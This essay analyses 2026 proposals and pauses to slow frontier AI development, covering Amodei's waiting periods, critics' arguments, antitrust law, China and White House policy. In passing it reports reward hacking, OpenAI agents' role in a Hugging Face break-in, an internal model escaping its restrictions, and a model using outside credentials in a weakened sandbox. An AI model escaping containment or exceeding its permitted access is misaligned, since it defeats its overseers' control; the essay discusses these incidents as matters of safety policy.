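But he probably understates what people could have done with more time in 2023. Longer testing had already revealed dangers in GPT-4, and developers knew about reward hacking, which was still a problem in 2026. More importantly, a lot of OpenAI's work in August was isolating programs, restricting internet access and reducing unnecessary permissions. Engineers can do much of this without a highly capable model to study. Legislators could have used the time too, though they would have had a less accurate idea of the dangers.

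The same argument could also be made every year. Next year's models will be more informative than this year's, so in 2027 somebody could use it to dismiss a pause in 2026. To avoid this, Amodei also has to claim that the danger is now so close that waiting for better evidence would do more harm than good, and he does so in his warning about the next 6 to 12 months. If he is right about that, the case for slowing down now doesn't depend on whether he was right about 2023.

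He had a strong reason to find his own argument convincing, which affects how much weight his judgement deserves, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic had just released the first version of Claude when the 2023 letter appeared, and a six-month pause would have made it harder for the company to catch up with OpenAI.

### How much delay is enough?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is trivial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. With one wait per generation, the waits would total 84 days.

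He calls this an optimistic estimate, partly because it assumes no research happens during the waits. If researchers keep working with older models and each new model would have doubled their speed, the total falls to 42 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months, which is much more useful but still less than the year or two Amodei wants. So Häggström is right that the 14-day rule can't achieve Amodei's stated aim, but it may still be worth having as a trial of how a company would apply such a rule.

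The six-week pretraining delay is harder to dismiss. Amodei calls it "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is modest in terms of capability. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they grow by about 25 percent in six weeks. ABC News reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve, so the delay offsets only a small part of a year's acceleration.

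Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that safety requires years of delay and an international agreement, which fits his organisation's proposal to put off superintelligence until 2040. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public campaign for such an agreement, called Team Human, alongside the Accord. If the problem needs years of research, a series of short pauses by individual companies can't solve it. Short pauses can still give engineers time to fix specific security problems, some of which take only weeks.

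Häggström also thinks that Anthropic should stop even if its competitors don't. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. Supporters of this view call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top".

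*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out a weakness in that reply. By staying at the front, Anthropic encourages others to adopt its safety practices, but also to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can still set an example from second place, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead without losing all its influence. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three labs lowers the risk considerably, but much less than a common rule does. This supports doing more than Anthropic has done, but it doesn't show that stopping completely would be better than staying and pressing for such a rule.

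### Suspicions about commercial motives

Sacks responded to the September essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to get rules that keep out competitors. Members of Congress were demanding action before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have volunteered to slow down because it was their best chance of avoiding harsher rules.

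These suspicions are reasonable. A limit on the speed of the whole frontier could help a company that is already there, since it would have less reason to fear being overtaken. Anthropic announced its November delay 11 days after first selling shares to the public, and its share price rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is little evidence of what caused the rise, but it gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At the same time, according to Basu, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

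Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he says that following the rules should not protect an AI company from lawsuits over harm caused by its negligence. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic's measures also partly meet Sacks's challenge, since the company adopted them without a law requiring it to. The motives are probably mixed, and in Bueno de Mesquita's model a firm can sincerely want common rules for selfish reasons. The motives matter less for safety than whether outsiders can verify the measures and whether companies keep them when they become expensive.

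### China and the limits of a Western slowdown

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. If they slow down more than that, he wrote in September, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, but he thinks researchers need an extra year or two. By his figures, American companies can't safely give researchers all that time unless China slows down too or the companies extend their lead.

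He thinks the United States should seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on exports of advanced chips. He also welcomed the steps the White House had taken towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding during an emergency, but it wouldn't limit development.

The two halves of this strategy may conflict, because the people asking China to cooperate on slowing down also want to keep it behind. A critique from Fudan University in Shanghai, written about Anthropic's proposal in June, portrays the call for a slowdown as part of a safety narrative that strengthens Anthropic's market position, and emphasises the company's deep involvement in American defence and national security. Chinese officials who share this view would have little reason to trust a proposal from Anthropic, even if they worried about the same risks.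 The proposal would be more credible if it came from governments and included limits on American companies that China could check.

There is also a safety argument for continuing to move quickly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models soon is to defend against other AI systems, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument is most persuasive for cybersecurity, where a model that finds flaws can help people fix them. It doesn't require using each new model immediately to build its successor, so a company could accept Amodei's waiting period and still use the model for defence.

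### The White House declines to brake

The biggest obstacle to a common rule in the United States has been the president. On the day of the Accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to be more important than the Industrial Revolution. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump accepted more safety checks but refused to slow AI development.

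This position is consistent if the main danger comes from careless companies, because audits can catch carelessness however fast development moves. It is much less convincing if the danger is that nobody yet knows how to control the next generation of models, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its procedures but can't supply the missing knowledge.

American policy could change. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that demands for restrictions on AI development are growing. Amodei's outline would give Congress specific measures to consider. Besides the waiting period, they include risk assessments, compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and embedded evaluators. The outline would also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.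 Depending on the thresholds, this could stop a company for much longer than six weeks.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The two companies now agree that some limit is needed, but they have not proposed the same one.

### Why the companies can't simply agree among themselves

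Even if every developer wanted to slow down, a private agreement to do so might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors that agreed to delay new products or cap their research could face prosecution and lawsuits from customers.

Companies that agree to slow AI development may break antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because a company can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An agreement to go slowly can also spare companies the cost of making their products safer. In 1969 the American government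 sued carmakers for allegedly conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled.

Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Without that support, each company can still slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and companies can jointly ask Congress for a law. The Accord also commits its signatories to meet regularly to develop safety standards. An agreement on how to test models is probably easier to defend in court than one on when to train them.

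This obstacle is a partial answer to Häggström's criticism. Anthropic says it would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days if its competitors had to do the same, but it can't safely make a deal with OpenAI to guarantee that. It needs a law, or at least a clear exemption from competition law. Stock exchanges could coordinate their circuit breakers because a regulator approved a common rule, and AI developers have no such regulator. But competition law doesn't prevent Anthropic on its own from waiting longer than 14 days.

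### Did anyone else slow down?

The slowdowns have not spread widely so far. Anthropic also paused some training around the end of the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in early September that such temporary changes were a good first step, but he wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across the whole frontier. He thought companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. Musk and Hassabis endorsed pacing without committing xAI or Google to any delay. In November OpenAI responded to Anthropic's postponement with proposals but did not postpone anything itself.

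OpenAI did not necessarily do less research when it paused its largest training run. According to Fortune (2026), the company ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The training run was still on hold then, and OpenAI had not yet moved much of its work on Astra to more secure systems. The experiments may have been small, and some may have been about safety, so this doesn't prove that capability research continued at full speed. But it shows that a company can pause a few large runs without pausing its research. AI agents now help researchers run many more experiments, which can offset part of a delay.

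This is roughly what the race models predict when no rule binds everyone. A company accepts a short delay when it has an urgent problem to fix or can spare a few weeks, and its rivals praise the decision without copying it. It is too early to say whether the November delay will change this pattern, since rivals have had less than a week to respond.

### Did the extra time make AI safer?

The clearest gain is in OpenAI's monitoring. The company extended it while some of its training was on hold, and thinks the extended monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI might have managed this without the pause, because it already had similar software. But staff have more time for such work when they are not busy with a major training run, and the company had not done it while it was moving faster.

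GPT-6 Astra's better safety scores are weaker evidence that the pause helped. The model misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI says it began applying its alignment methods at more stages of training. But OpenAI did not train a version of GPT-6 Astra without the pause, so nobody can separate the effect of the extra time from that of other changes to the model.

The September pause suggests that OpenAI had become better at detecting problems and more willing to stop training, even if containment remained poor. It noticed this problem itself, whereas in July it had learned of its agents' role from Hugging Face's disclosure. But if an internal model escaped its restrictions after the work of July and August, that work was not enough to contain it.

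Anthropic's delay has not had time to produce results. Mythos 5.2's low rate of using outside credentials in a weakened sandbox predates the delay, so it was not a result of it. Outsiders would learn more in January if Anthropic announced in advance which safety results would lead it to postpone training again, and let its embedded evaluators report whether those results occurred. Otherwise, the company alone will judge whether six weeks was enough, at a time when each further week of delay would reduce its lead.
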